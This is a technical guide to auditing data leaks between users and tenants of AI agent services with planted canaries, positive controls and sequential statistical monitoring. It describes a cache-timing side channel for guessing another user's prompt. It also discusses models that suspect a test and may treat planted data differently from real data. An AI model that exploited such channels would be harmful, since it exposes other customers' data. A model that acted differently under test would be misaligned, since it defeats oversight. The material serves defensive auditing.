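B can sometimes learn A's information without it appearing in any message, note or log that B can read. A service can cache the intermediate results of processing a prompt so that it replies faster to later requests that begin with the same text. If users share this cache, B can guess how A's prompt began, send the guess and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone recently sent the same text.

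B is very unlikely to guess a long random string in one go, but could try a short list of possibilities. If a clinic's requests all begin with the same form and differ only in the diagnosis, B can try one diagnosis after another and see which gets a fast reply. A detector that searches text won't detect this leak, however well it recognises paraphrase. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude side channels, the general name for such indirect signals, from their study.

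The auditor can still use a canary to test for this leak by measuring response time instead of searching for text. A sends a long random text, then B sends the same text and measures how long the first word of the reply takes to arrive. For comparison, B also times random texts of the same length that A never sent, mixing the two kinds in random order so that changes in server load don't bias the result. B can time each text only once, because B's own request may put it in the cache.

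Suppose a cached text saves 200 milliseconds on average, and reply times otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds. About 28 timings each for cached and uncached texts would then give an 80% chance of detecting the shared cache, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Halving the saving would quadruple the number of timings needed. Keeping a separate cache for each tenant closes this channel.

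A refusal can also leak information. If B asks for "the merger agreement with Orion" and the agent answers that B lacks permission to see it, B learns that the agreement exists. Searching the reply for the agreement's text would not detect this leak. An auditor who planted such a document in half of the trials would detect it by comparing the replies B received with and without the document.

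## Which canaries make the test strongest?

The best canary depends on where the leak is. A long random string is the strongest test of software that copies text unchanged, such as a cache or a search filter. An invented but ordinary-looking fact is more likely to leak when a model decides what to save or repeat. An auditor who plants both in the same message can measure how many leaks a test with the string alone would miss.

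### Five steps from planting to detection

Imagine that the filter between A and B has failed, so B's agent can search A's notes. The canary still has to pass five steps before the auditor sees it. The agent must save it, keep it when summarising, retrieve it for B's request and repeat it in the answer, and the detector must recognise it. With plausible chances for each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded,

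0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.26

None of these numbers looks alarming, but with them the auditor would miss about three failures in four. If 300 probes, each with its own canary, all came back clean, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such failures would be 3.9%, rather than the 1% it would be if the auditor caught every failure.

The first two steps happen once per canary, however many probes follow. If all 300 probes look for the same canary, there is a 52% chance that it never reached the stored notes, which would make every probe useless. The auditor can avoid this by planting many canaries and counting only those that A can still retrieve, which raises the sensitivity in this example to 53%. If the auditor also searches B's assembled context instead of B's answer, B no longer has to repeat the canary for it to be detected, and the sensitivity rises to about 67%.

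The wording of the probe affects whether the agent repeats the canary. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran teams of agents through long scripted tasks with a protected value in the records. The agents disclosed the value in 25.9% of turns with a request for confirmation, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for each of the other kinds of turn.

Detectors need checking on the system under test. Ogundoyin and Ikram took their detection method from *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), the benchmark of agent teams described earlier, which counts a leak when the judge's score reaches 0.72. With a different judge, on new runs of tasks from the same benchmark, that cut-off would have caught 26 of 32 hand-labelled leaks, while a cut-off of 0.50 caught 30 without raising more false alarms. The researchers chose 0.50 using the same examples, so the real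 improvement may be smaller.

### Six kinds of canary

Published comparisons cover only some of the kinds below, so the ratings are rough judgements based on how each kind works.

| Canary | Risk of a false match | Survival when reworded | Resemblance to real data | Risk of filtering or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | Practically none if long | Poor | Resembles passwords and keys, not personal facts | Moderate, since security tools look for leaked keys |
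| Row of rare words or word fragments | Very low if long | Poor | Low | Moderate, since it looks like damaged text |
| Fake identifier in a valid format | Low for the exact number | Fair | High | High, since privacy filters look for these formats |
| False fact about the world | High if the claim is simple | Fair | Low | Moderate, since the model may correct it |
| Realistic invented fact | Depends on how rare it is | Good | High | About the same as for real facts |
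| Semantic canary (a combination of meanings or habits) | Depends on how many parts must match | Good | High if well chosen | Low |

El Yagoubi and colleagues made their fake identifiers realistic enough to pass validity checks. Their card numbers, for example, satisfied the Luhn checksum, which determines the last digit from the others. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes this check, so a valid format is weak evidence of a leak, and the detector should search for the exact planted number. The auditor also has to make sure the number doesn't belong to a real person.

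Fake identifiers can make a system look safer than it is. If an output filter redacts every card number, an auditor who plants only card numbers will find no leaks, even if the system leaks diagnoses.

The main problem with using false facts as canaries is that a model may correct them. An agent that reads "the sun rises in the west", one of the canaries in *ContextLeak*, may omit it or answer that the sun rises in the east. An invented fact about a person gives the model nothing to correct. The fact should be rare, like the attributes that Jarin and colleagues gave their invented users, and the test still needs control accounts to measure how often the model guesses it by chance.

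### What training audits say about random canaries

The best measurements of canary design come from audits of training, where the canary has to leave a trace in the model's parameters. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned ten small models on conversations, some of which ended in a one-token canary, then tried to distinguish the planted canaries from others they had held back. The first two columns of the table give the share of planted canaries they identified at a false-positive rate of 1%. The last column gives the average lower bound on ε, at 95% confidence, for GPT-2 models trained with a claimed ε of 4.

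| Canary token | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Average of ten models | Bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2% | 23.6% | 0.09 |
| Unlikely according to the model | 7.2% | 27.6% | 0.23 |
| Rarest in the training data | 15.0% | 33.1% | 0.49 |
| Part of an unlikely pair | 19.2% | 35.3% | 0.54 |
| New to the vocabulary | 49.6% | 48.4% | 0.97 |

An auditor who used random tokens would have concluded that the private models leaked almost nothing. On average, the new tokens about doubled the detection rate, and the often-quoted increase from 4.2% to 49.6% is among the largest. On Llama-3.2-1B, the new tokens had a lower detection rate than random ones (28.2% against 44.2%) until the researchers raised the learning rate.

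New tokens work because the model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and fine-tuning mostly changes the lists for tokens that occur in the data. If a token occurs only in canaries, its list shows clearly whether the canary was in the data.

Mitchell and colleagues looked for canaries that are unusual but still resemble real text. They prompted the model Gemma 3 to write e-mails for an American energy company around 2000, and raised its temperature setting to make unlikely words more common. They then fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version on the Enron e-mails with these canaries mixed in.

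The best temperature for generating canaries depended on the attack. High temperatures, up to 3, where the text looks like noise, worked best for guessing which canaries were in the training data. Canaries generated at moderate temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5 beat every older kind of canary when the attack tried to make the model complete them. Canaries made of completely random tokens did poorly in the guessing attack unless each one appeared 30 times.

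The best temperature also depended on how much of the model the training could change. Mitchell and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the best temperature was 0.8 to 1.0 with the smallest add-on they tried and 2 with the largest. After training with a little privacy noise, only the sampled e-mails revealed leakage above the level the researchers considered worrying, so an auditor using any older kind of canary would have passed the model.

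### Canaries made by optimisation

Two groups have used optimisation to design canaries for image classifiers. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly train a small model and adjust the pixels of 1,000 canary images to make the model do well on the canaries it trained on and badly on the rest. On a standard set of photographs, with a claimed ε of 8, these canaries raised the audited bound from 0.41 for random images to 0.73. For models pretrained on public images, they raised it from 0.69 to 1.21. At a claimed ε of 1 there was no consistent gain. A simpler method suggested by a reviewer then did better on these photographs.

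Dagréou and colleagues also penalise canaries that resemble each other, because similar canaries make each other harder to detect. At a false-positive rate of 5%, their audit identified 31% of the planted canaries, compared with 15% for those of Boglioni and colleagues and 5% for random images. Their canaries took 1.2 hours to craft instead of four or five days. But ordinary images with the wrong label, which take no effort to make, reached 22%. On a second set of photographs, they reached 33%, compared with 35% for the optimised canaries.

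### What carries over to memory and retrieval

Much of this evidence depends on gradient training, which changes the model's parameters, but an agent doesn't change them when it saves notes. A customer can't add tokens to the model's vocabulary, and the best temperature for a LoRA adapter doesn't help predict which notes a search will return.

Strange canaries may even weaken the test when an agent summarises its conversations. In training, an unexpected token tends to affect the model strongly because the prediction error is largest there. Summarising gives such tokens no similar advantage, and Chen and colleagues' agents lost most of their random tokens when they condensed conversations.

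A poor choice of canary can still hide a leak, however many probes the auditor runs, and held-back canaries can still serve as a control group. Canaries can also interfere with each other during retrieval. If 50 of A's notes begin "my private session token is" and the agent retrieves six notes per request, each request can return at most six of the canaries. Notes on different subjects compete less for those six places.

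### Canaries that survive rewriting

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies how to trace a harmful agent to the account that runs it. An investigator plants a canary in a message or web page that the agent will read, and the company hosting the model searches its logs for the canary. The researchers distinguish lexical canaries, which are exact strings, from semantic canaries, which consist of meaning, style or structure.

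When nobody tried to hide anything, the search found every reference code planted in a conversation. But an operator who rewrites all incoming text can destroy the exact match without knowing which string was the canary. A memory system that summarises every conversation has much the same effect, even if nobody intends to hide anything. Chocron and colleagues point out that transcribing speech and shortening long conversations can also alter a string.

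Their semantic canaries are combinations. For conversations, they listed 30 habits of writing, secretly picked five, and had a language model work them into the user's messages. A classifier then looked for the habits in the logs. For this to work against someone who knows the method, they set four conditions:

- The list of possible properties is large compared with the number picked.
- All the properties are about equally common in ordinary text.
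- Each one looks normal where it appears.
- Each one carries information the agent needs, so removing it makes the agent worse at its task.

The table shows how often they found the planted combination.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | No rewriting | General rewriting | Rewriter knows the list | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
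| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rewriting did little damage, but false matches are a serious problem for a leakage audit. At a false-match rate of 1.5%, 10,000 clean conversations would produce about 150 false alarms. Planting nine habits and requiring six of them for a match cut the rate to 0.2%, but detection fell to 79%. The marked web pages and hacking exercises were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the combinations easier to find.

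In an ordinary leak between customers nobody is trying to remove the canary, so the fourth condition matters most. An agent is more likely to keep a fact it will need later. An auditor could invent an office move with five details, such as the city, the month and the removal firm, each with 20 equally plausible values. If a summary keeps each detail with a probability of 70%, the required number of matches has a large effect:

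| Details that must match | Canaries recognisable after summarising | Chance that an unrelated office move matches |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 17% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| At least 4 | 53% | 1 in 33,000 |
| At least 3 | 84% | 1 in 860 |

Four is a reasonable choice here. The calculation assumes that the details survive independently, whereas a real summary may drop the whole subject.

### Testing the test with a deliberate leak

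The five probabilities at the start of this section were invented, and an auditor can measure the real ones with a positive control. The operator makes a staging copy of the service, with the same software but no real customers, and switches off one filter. The auditor plants canaries in A's accounts in the usual way, runs the usual probes from B's accounts and counts how many canaries pass each step. With 60 canaries in 60 separate accounts, the result might be:

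| Step | Canaries left |
|---|---|
| Planted | 60 |
| Saved in A's memory | 54 |
| Still there after summarising | 38 |
| In B's assembled context | 30 |
| In B's answer | 24 |
| Flagged by the detector | 23 |

The estimated sensitivity is 23 out of 60, or 38%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 26% to 52%. Allowing for error in both estimates, 300 independent clean probes on the real service would give a ceiling of about 4.7%. Summarising lost 16 canaries and the detector missed only one, so a better detector would hardly help.

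The operator should then switch the filter back on and repeat the test with new canaries, which should no longer reach B. Each route needs its own positive control, because disabling the search filter doesn't test the cache. The estimate holds only if the staged leak resembles real ones.

A quicker check is to write a marker directly into each log, message and tool call, then search for it. El Yagoubi and colleagues use their simplest canaries partly to confirm that the recording works. If the search can't find a marker the auditor put there, a clean result from that channel is not evidence that nothing leaked.

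### Pairing a string with a fact

A matched set puts different kinds of canary in the same message, so that they start under the same conditions. A user might write, "My booking code is 9f27c1e4a86b, and I need a ground-floor room because I'm recovering from a torn Achilles tendon." The code is the random string and the injury is the ordinary fact. With the filter off in the staging copy, 100 such messages might give these results:

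| | String appears | String does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Fact appears | 28 | 41 |
| Fact does not appear | 2 | 29 |

The fact of an injury leaked 69 times, but the string appeared in only 28 of those leaks (41%, 95% interval 29% to 53%). An auditor who searched only for strings would have missed more than half of them. This ratio applies to one agent and one kind of fact, and the auditor should measure it again when the operator changes how the agent summarises.

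A strange code may change how the agent treats the whole message, so some accounts should get the fact without the code. As controls, other accounts should get messages that mention a different injury or no injury.

The order of the trials should also be random. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared 244 pairs of runs that differed only in the protected value, which nobody had disclosed in either run. After five turns, a classifier could tell the two runs apart 56.6% of the time from features such as the number of tool calls, which looked like a hidden leak. But the researchers had always generated the same member of each pair first, so they could not separate the effect of the value from that of the order. They attributed the result to how they had built the data.

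### If the model suspects a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and a note containing the words "canary token" gives them good reason to. It is unclear whether this suspicion changes what they save or repeat from planted data. A model might withhold an obvious canary but still pass on a real diagnosis, in which case the audit would understate leakage. It might also repeat the canary because it recognises it as harmless.

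An auditor can test this in the staging copy by planting the same fact in ordinary requests and in messages that look like tests. If the fact leaks 60% of the time in ordinary requests and 45% of the time in test-like messages, about 170 trials of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model's reasoning is visible, the auditor can also search it for mentions of a test, but a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

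A model's suspicion of a canary can affect the test only where the model makes a choice. A faulty cache returns the wrong customer's answer whether or not the model is suspicious. Searching B's assembled context also avoids part of the problem, because the software puts A's note there before the model in B's session can react to it.

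## How can a leakage audit run continuously in production?

An operator can set up synthetic customers that plant canaries every day and search for each other's. The software is fairly simple, but interpreting months of results is harder. Daily checks create many chances for a false alarm, though long random canaries with exact matching nearly eliminate that risk. Every update to the agent also makes older results less relevant, and a rare leak can still go unnoticed for months.

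### What operators have published

Little has been published about continuous canary audits of agents. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends periodically planting canaries in one tenant's context and scanning other tenants' outputs for them, but it is a position paper without results. Redfox Cybersecurity's guide, *testing multi tenant ai applications for data leakage*, describes the same test with two tenants. Liu recorded the exact assembled context in repeated runs with a real model. The contexts matched a baseline that a person had approved, but Liu has not published the evidence.

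Two related audits ran on live commercial systems. In 2020 Google trained the word-prediction model of its Gboard keyboard on the phones of Spanish-language users. Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020), in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, added 189 synthetic devices to the real ones. The synthetic devices carried 27 canaries, each a sequence of five random words. Given a canary's first two words, the model completed none of the nine canaries that only one device carried, but all six that 16 devices each held at least 14 times. The researchers ran the experiment only once because training took three weeks.

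The other audit, *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested for leaks between customers at 17 companies that sell access to language models. In September and October 2024, the researchers ran the timing test for shared caches described earlier, with 250 timings of texts whose first 4,750 tokens they had already sent from another customer account, and 250 of new random texts. They found that seven companies shared a cache of processed prompts among all their customers on at least one model. After the researchers reported this, at least five companies made changes. The audit shows that outsiders can test commercial services for leaks between customers, although it did not run continuously.

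### Synthetic customers and a registry

Suppose a vendor has 10,000 tenants, 20 of them synthetic, and handles a million queries a day. The vendor gives each synthetic tenant several users and the same software and settings as real customers. Testing a boundary requires accounts on both sides, such as two tenants, two colleagues with different permissions, or a group chat and someone outside it, except that one user with two sessions is enough to test a boundary between sessions.

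Before planting anything, the operator should list every place that keeps data between requests. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* names search indexes, answer caches, long-term memory, caches of tool results and reused sandboxes, and estimates that most teams' lists are only half as long as they should be. The daily routine then has five steps:

1. A script plants new canaries through the routes customers use, such as chats, uploaded files and tool results. Some messages pair a random string with an ordinary fact.
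2. After the agent has had time to summarise, the script checks that the owner can still retrieve each canary.
3. Accounts on the other side run the probes. Some overlap with the owner's requests to catch caching faults, and others follow days or weeks later.
4. The detector searches every available channel for all live canaries.
5. The software compares each match with a registry of what the script planted.

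The registry records each canary's text, owner, permitted audience, place and time of planting, and expiry date. It also needs a history of permissions, because the audience can change. If A shares a document with B on Tuesday, the canary in it may properly appear in B's session on Wednesday. The agent must not be able to search the registry, or it could find the canaries there and set off false alarms.

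Each planting should use a different string, because an audit across a boundary has to establish whose data leaked and when the script planted the string, and also detect the copying itself. Xie and colleagues can reuse strings across documents because their system only needs to detect copying.

Some probes should be long conversations. Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025), in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, had one language model try to coax a protected fact out of another. The chance of a leak on any one turn peaked after 10 to 20 exchanges and then fell, so an audit with only single questions would have missed the peak.

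### Where to search

The operator can search at several points between the stored data and the user.

| Capture point | What a forbidden canary there means | Who can search it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved notes and documents | The search filter failed, even if the model ignored the result | Operator |
| Assembled context | A's text reached the model in B's session | Operator, or a customer that runs its own agent |
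| Messages between agents and saved notes | The leak may spread to later sessions | Operator |
| Tool calls | A's text went to another program, possibly at another company | Operator, or a customer that runs the tool |
| Logs and caches | Other staff or later requests may get a copy | Operator, and customers for their own logs |
| Final answer | B's user could read A's text | Anyone with an account on B's side |

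The assembled context is the most useful of these because it includes text from every route into the model. Liu's system records it when the software sends the request, so the auditor sees exactly what the model received. The final answer is still worth searching. If the string is in B's answer but not in B's context or the model's raw output, the fault is in how the service delivers replies, as it was at ChatGPT in March 2023.

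An outside auditor without the operator's help can observe only the agent's answers, their timing and any e-mails it sends. A customer can observe these too, but needs a second tenant to test the boundary between tenants properly. El Yagoubi and colleagues also list the files an agent creates as a leakage channel, and customers can usually search those.

The detector can remain simple. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) describes one that removes everything except letters and digits before searching for the canary, and also decodes text in base64, a common encoding. It would catch a canary with a space after every character, which edit distance misses.

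Logging every context creates a new risk, because the log is one more store that holds every customer's data. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* warns that monitoring services often mix tenants' records. The operator can keep the full text for synthetic accounts, but for real customers it's safer to search the text as it passes through and save only the matches.

### Tracing a match

When the audit finds a match, the operator first checks for ordinary explanations, such as a probe that contained the canary or a permission the registry had missed. If there are none, a long random string in the wrong context is proof of a leak, even if nobody can reproduce it. The operator should save the records before they expire and, if possible, switch off the route that leaked.

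The operator next has to find where the string first crossed the boundary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a record for every step at which an agent moves information, including retrieval, summarising, saving and delegating. Each record lists the text's sources and its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content. It also contains the previous record's hash, which makes later tampering detectable. An operator could use these records to trace a canary from B's answer back to a summary, and from there to A's original message.

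Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 scripted runs and planted a fault in half of them. Their records identified the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 10.8% and 16.7% for two ordinary kinds of log. Without the links between sources, the figure fell to 48.3%. They designed the faults as well as the records, so real failures may be harder to trace. The overhead was low, with an average of 524 bytes per record and a typical delay of less than a tenth of a millisecond. A hash can't reveal a canary inside a longer text, however, so the detector has to search the text itself.

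The canary is harmless, but the same fault may have exposed real customers' data. The operator therefore has to search the records of real traffic for other uses of that route where the requester didn't own the data. After the repair, the operator repeats the probe with new canaries and includes a positive control to show that the test still works.

### Rotation, expiry and training data

Canaries need to be replaced regularly. Once a canary has leaked, or someone has pasted it into a bug report, later matches are hard to interpret. Notes containing old canaries also rank lower in search as an account fills up, so an audit that relies on them may no longer test much.

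Each canary should have two expiry dates. On the first, the script stops probing for the canary and deletes it the way a customer would. The detector keeps searching for it until the second date, perhaps months later, because an old summary containing it can resurface. This also tests deletion, since the canary should be gone even from its owner's account after the first date.

A leaked canary may end up in a real user's saved memories. Operators can use the registry to find and remove every copy. Canaries should contain no instructions or alarming claims, in case a customer reads one.

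Canaries can also spread through the operator's own work. tianpan.co's *Tenancy Leaks Through Few-Shot Examples* (2026) describes how engineers copy good examples from customers' conversations into the instructions that every customer's agent receives. A canary in such an example would reach every tenant, and the resulting alarm would be a true one because real customers' data can take the same path.

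To keep canaries out of training data, the operator can mark the synthetic accounts and remove their text when exporting data for training. The live service must ignore the mark, or the audit will test accounts that are treated differently from those of ordinary customers. A few synthetic accounts should be left unmarked and rely only on the opt-out setting that ordinary customers use. If their canaries appear in the training files, the opt-out has failed, and the operator can discover this before training begins.

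### Synthetic accounts and real traffic

Synthetic customers have less history and more predictable requests than real ones, which can hide leaks. They may also be more active, which makes leakage look worse than it is. Google's synthetic devices took part in training 10 to 100 times as often as real phones, because they were always available and skipped the scheduling that limits how often a phone participates.

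Two checks on real traffic narrow the gap. The first searches every customer's outputs for the synthetic tenants' canaries. This makes each real query a probe, although the stored data is still artificial.

The second check needs no canaries. Zhang and colleagues recommend raising an alarm whenever a cached item belongs to a different tenant from the one requesting it, and the same comparison works for retrieved notes. This matters for faults like the one at ChatGPT, where a probe would usually return a real customer's data, which a search for canaries would miss. Ownership labels can be wrong or missing, so the comparison complements the canaries but can't replace them.

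### Daily checks and false alarms

Suppose a language model judges 500 probes a day and wrongly flags 4.8% of clean ones, like the judge in El Yagoubi and colleagues' benchmark. If nothing leaks, the operator should expect about 24 false flags a day. Suppose the operator raises an alarm when the daily count exceeds a threshold that false flags alone would exceed on only 5% of days. Even with no leaks, the operator would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days and should expect about 18 in a year.

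More frequent checks make this worse. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a common way to monitor a judge, repeating a standard test at the 5% level after every new result. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

An accidental exact match with a 128-bit random canary remains practically impossible even after ten years of daily searches, so the operator can search continuously and treat every unexplained match as a leak.

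### Adding up clean probes

The operator will also want to know when there are enough clean results to say that the leak rate is below some limit p₀. An e-process lets the operator decide this without choosing the number of probes beforehand. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the leak rate is at least p₀. The bettor starts with 1 unit, multiplies it by 1/(1 − p₀) after each clean probe, and loses everything after a hit.

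If the true leak rate is p and the detector is perfect, the average multiplier is

(1 − p) × 1/(1 − p₀) + p × 0 = (1 − p)/(1 − p₀)

This is at most 1 whenever p is at least p₀, so if the claim is true, the bettor can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 1 in 20. If the bettor reaches 20 units, the operator can reject the claim with 95% confidence, however often anyone checked the results. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes a similar monitor for a deployed classifier. Staff can check the monitor after each prediction or at the end of a shift.

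For a limit of 0.001, the value is 1.65 after 500 clean probes and 7.4 after 2,000. It passes 20 after 2,995, which takes six days at 500 probes a day. A test with the sample size fixed in advance needs the same number, so checking early requires no extra probes here. Only an unbroken clean run can reach 20, so checking along the way doesn't add another way to pass.

If the audit detects only 40% of leaks, the multiplier becomes 1/(1 − 0.4p₀), and reaching 20 takes 7,488 clean probes, or 15 days. The method also assumes that, if the claim is true, each new probe has at least a probability p₀ of leaking, whatever happened before. Drawing every probe afresh from the stated distribution satisfies this assumption, unlike asking the same account the same question 2,995 times.

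### After a hit

A single hit permanently sets the value to zero. The leak rate may still be below 0.001, but this series of bets can no longer show it. The operator should repair the fault, plant new canaries and restart the value at 1. The new result applies to the repaired system, and the report should include both series.

Restarting without a repair would be misleading. At a leak rate of exactly 0.001, a perfect detector would register about 180 leaks in a year of 500 daily probes. About nine of the intervals between leaks would, by chance, contain at least 2,995 clean probes, and each could look like a successful audit. An operator who can't find the cause but wants to continue can plan for repeated attempts from the start, with thresholds of 40, 80, 160 and so on for successive attempts. This keeps the total chance of a false all-clear at 5%.

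Where occasional leaks are tolerable, for example among colleagues who share an agent, the bettor can stake half the money on each probe. A hit then halves the value instead of reducing it to zero. Reaching a value of 20 takes 5,987 clean probes if there are no hits, and 7,373 if there is one.

### Monitoring with an imperfect judge

For a judge's flags, the operator bets in the other direction, against the claim that the flag rate is still normal. Suppose the normal rate is 5% and the operator wants to detect a rise to 10%. Each flag doubles the bet's value, and each unflagged probe multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If the rate rises to 10%, the value passes 20 after about 145 probes, provided the bet started when the rate rose.

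In practice the rise may come after months of normal results, which push the bet's value close to zero. After one normal month at 500 probes a day, the bet would need more than three weeks to recover. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting new bets continually. In one version, the value resets to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With a threshold of 182,500, the average time to a false alarm is then at least 182,500 probes, or a year, but a rise to 10% would trigger an alarm after about 590 probes, a little over a day. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves a related limit, under which the chance of a false alarm in the first month would be at most 15,000/182,500, or 8%.

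These methods detect large changes but are slow to detect small ones. A leak rate of 0.001 raises the flag rate only from 4.8% to about 4.9%, and detecting that increase would take roughly 350,000 probes, or two years, even with the optimal bet.

The operator also has to estimate the normal flag rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that when a monitor learns its baseline from a sample, its guarantee is no longer exact and holds only with high probability over the choice of sample.

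The judge itself may change when its supplier updates the model. To detect this, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples labelled by people. Because the examples stay the same, a shift in their scores means the judge has changed. In tests on the quality of answers and summaries, this method recognised an unannounced model update as a change in the judge in all 60 runs of its main configuration. For a leakage audit, the fixed set should include both outputs with known leaks and outputs without leaks.

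### Testing a privacy claim one result at a time

González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, use the same kind of betting to test a claimed privacy loss. The auditor runs a program repeatedly on two datasets that differ by one record, and bets that the outputs differ by more than the claim allows. Their measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is the largest gap in average score between the two sets of outputs, over all scoring functions of limited size. They prove that an (ε, δ)-differentially private program must satisfy

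MMD ≤ √2 × (1 − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε))

Call the right-hand side τ. For each new pair of outputs, X with the record and Y without it, the auditor multiplies the running value by

1 + λ(f(X) − f(Y) − τ)

Here f is the scoring function and λ is the size of the bet. The method learns both from earlier pairs and fixes them before it sees the next one. If the program meets its claimed guarantee, the average multiplier is at most 1, so a running product of 20 is again evidence against the guarantee at 95% confidence.

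The researchers tried this on six programs that calculate an average and add noise, four of them with deliberate privacy faults. At a claimed ε of 0.01, the test detected three of the faulty programs in all 20 repetitions, after an average of 192 to 331 samples. It detected the fourth in 85% of repetitions, after about 1,140 samples. An earlier test with a fixed sample size missed two of the four faults even with 500,000 samples. The new test raised no false alarms on the two correct programs.

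It also detected a faulty version of DP-SGD during training, after an average of 60 observations, although this required access to the internal updates. The method weakens above an ε of about 0.6, because the measured difference and the limit both approach their maximum. At a claimed ε of 0.1, it detected the hardest of the four faulty programs only 5% of the time.

For a boundary that should let nothing through, ε, δ and τ are all zero. A simple version for agents uses the coin-flip design with a canary and a decoy. The auditor guesses which one A holds, multiplies the test's value by 1.5 for a correct guess and by 0.5 for a wrong one, and stops when the value reaches 20. If B's outputs don't depend on A's data, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If they let the auditor guess correctly 80% of the time, the value reaches 20 after about 16 trials.

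### When old results stop counting

All these calculations apply only to the system that produced the results. If a developer changes the search code on Tuesday, Monday's clean probes are weak evidence that the new code checks permissions. The strict response is to restart the e-process at 1 after every change to the model, the index, the permissions or any other part that could affect the boundary.

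If the service changes every day, the e-process has to restart every day. Even with 500 clean probes a day and a perfect detector, the operator can then never claim a leak rate below about 0.6% for the current version. Running a separate e-process for each route helps, because the operator restarts only those that a change could affect. For example, a new model may change what the agent saves or repeats, but it won't change whether a cache stores tenants' answers separately. After each release, the operator can also run one planted canary through every route, which takes minutes and catches the simplest permission mistakes.

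Some changes come without notice, such as when a supplier replaces a model but keeps its name. The operator can allow for this by discounting old evidence gradually, for example by raising the e-process value to the power of 0.9 every night. At 500 clean probes a day and a limit of 0.001, the value then passes the threshold of 20 on the ninth day instead of the sixth and levels off at about 149. With a power of 0.8, it levels off at 12 and never reaches 20.

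Choosing between 0.9 and 0.8 requires judging how often the system changes. Discounting doesn't preserve the 95% guarantee after an unnoticed change, because the value can stay above 20 for days after a new fault appears.

### How long a new leak goes unnoticed

Suppose a faulty update raises the leak rate from zero to 0.001. With a sensitivity of 0.4, each probe has a 0.0004 chance of registering a leak, so the first alarm takes 2,500 probes on average, or five days at 500 probes a day. There is a 95% chance of an alarm within about 15 days.

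| Leak rate | Average delay | 95% chance of an alarm within |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Half a day | 1.5 days |
| 0.1% | 5 days | 15 days |
| 0.01% | 50 days | 150 days |
| 0.001% | 500 days | About 4 years |

If real queries leak as often as the probes, a service with a million queries a day will have about 5,000 leaks before the first alarm in every row of the table. A lower leak rate means fewer leaks each day but a proportionally longer delay. The average number of leaks before an alarm is

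queries per day ÷ (probes per day × sensitivity) = 1,000,000 ÷ (500 × 0.4) = 5,000

The operator can lower this number by running more probes or improving the sensitivity. If searching the assembled context raises the sensitivity to 67%, as in the earlier example, the number falls to about 3,000.

Searching real customers' outputs for canaries can help more. If 20 of the 10,000 tenants are synthetic and leaked data is equally likely to come from any tenant, one leak in 500 will expose a synthetic tenant's data. At a sensitivity of 0.4, the first alarm comes after about 1,250 leaks on average. This assumes the synthetic tenants are as busy as real ones, because a cache can't leak the data of a customer who never uses the service.

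### What an audit report should state

A reader needs enough detail to work out what the audit could have missed. The report should give:

- the dates, the software and model versions, and how the auditor treated earlier evidence after each change;
- the boundaries and routes tested, and the known ones left out;
- how the auditor chose the probes, how many there were, and how many looked for a canary that its owner could still retrieve;
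- the kinds of canary, the detectors and the capture points;
- the sensitivity measured with positive controls, with its uncertainty;
- every match and every restart, including matches that the auditor dismissed and the reasons;
- the upper bound on the leak rate, its confidence level, and the number of leaks a day it would allow at the service's actual traffic;
- the expected delay before the audit would detect a new leak;
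- who ran the audit, and who could have altered its records.

The vendor in this section might report a clean result like this: "From 1 to 15 June we sent 7,500 independent probes, drawn at random from our list of common requests, between 20 synthetic tenants on release 4.2. No planted string appeared in another tenant's search results, assembled context, tool calls or answers. The same audit detected 80 of 200 deliberate leaks. With 95% confidence, the leak rate for such requests is below 0.15%, which would allow up to 1,500 leaks a day at our traffic. We did not test voice calls or files shared by link."
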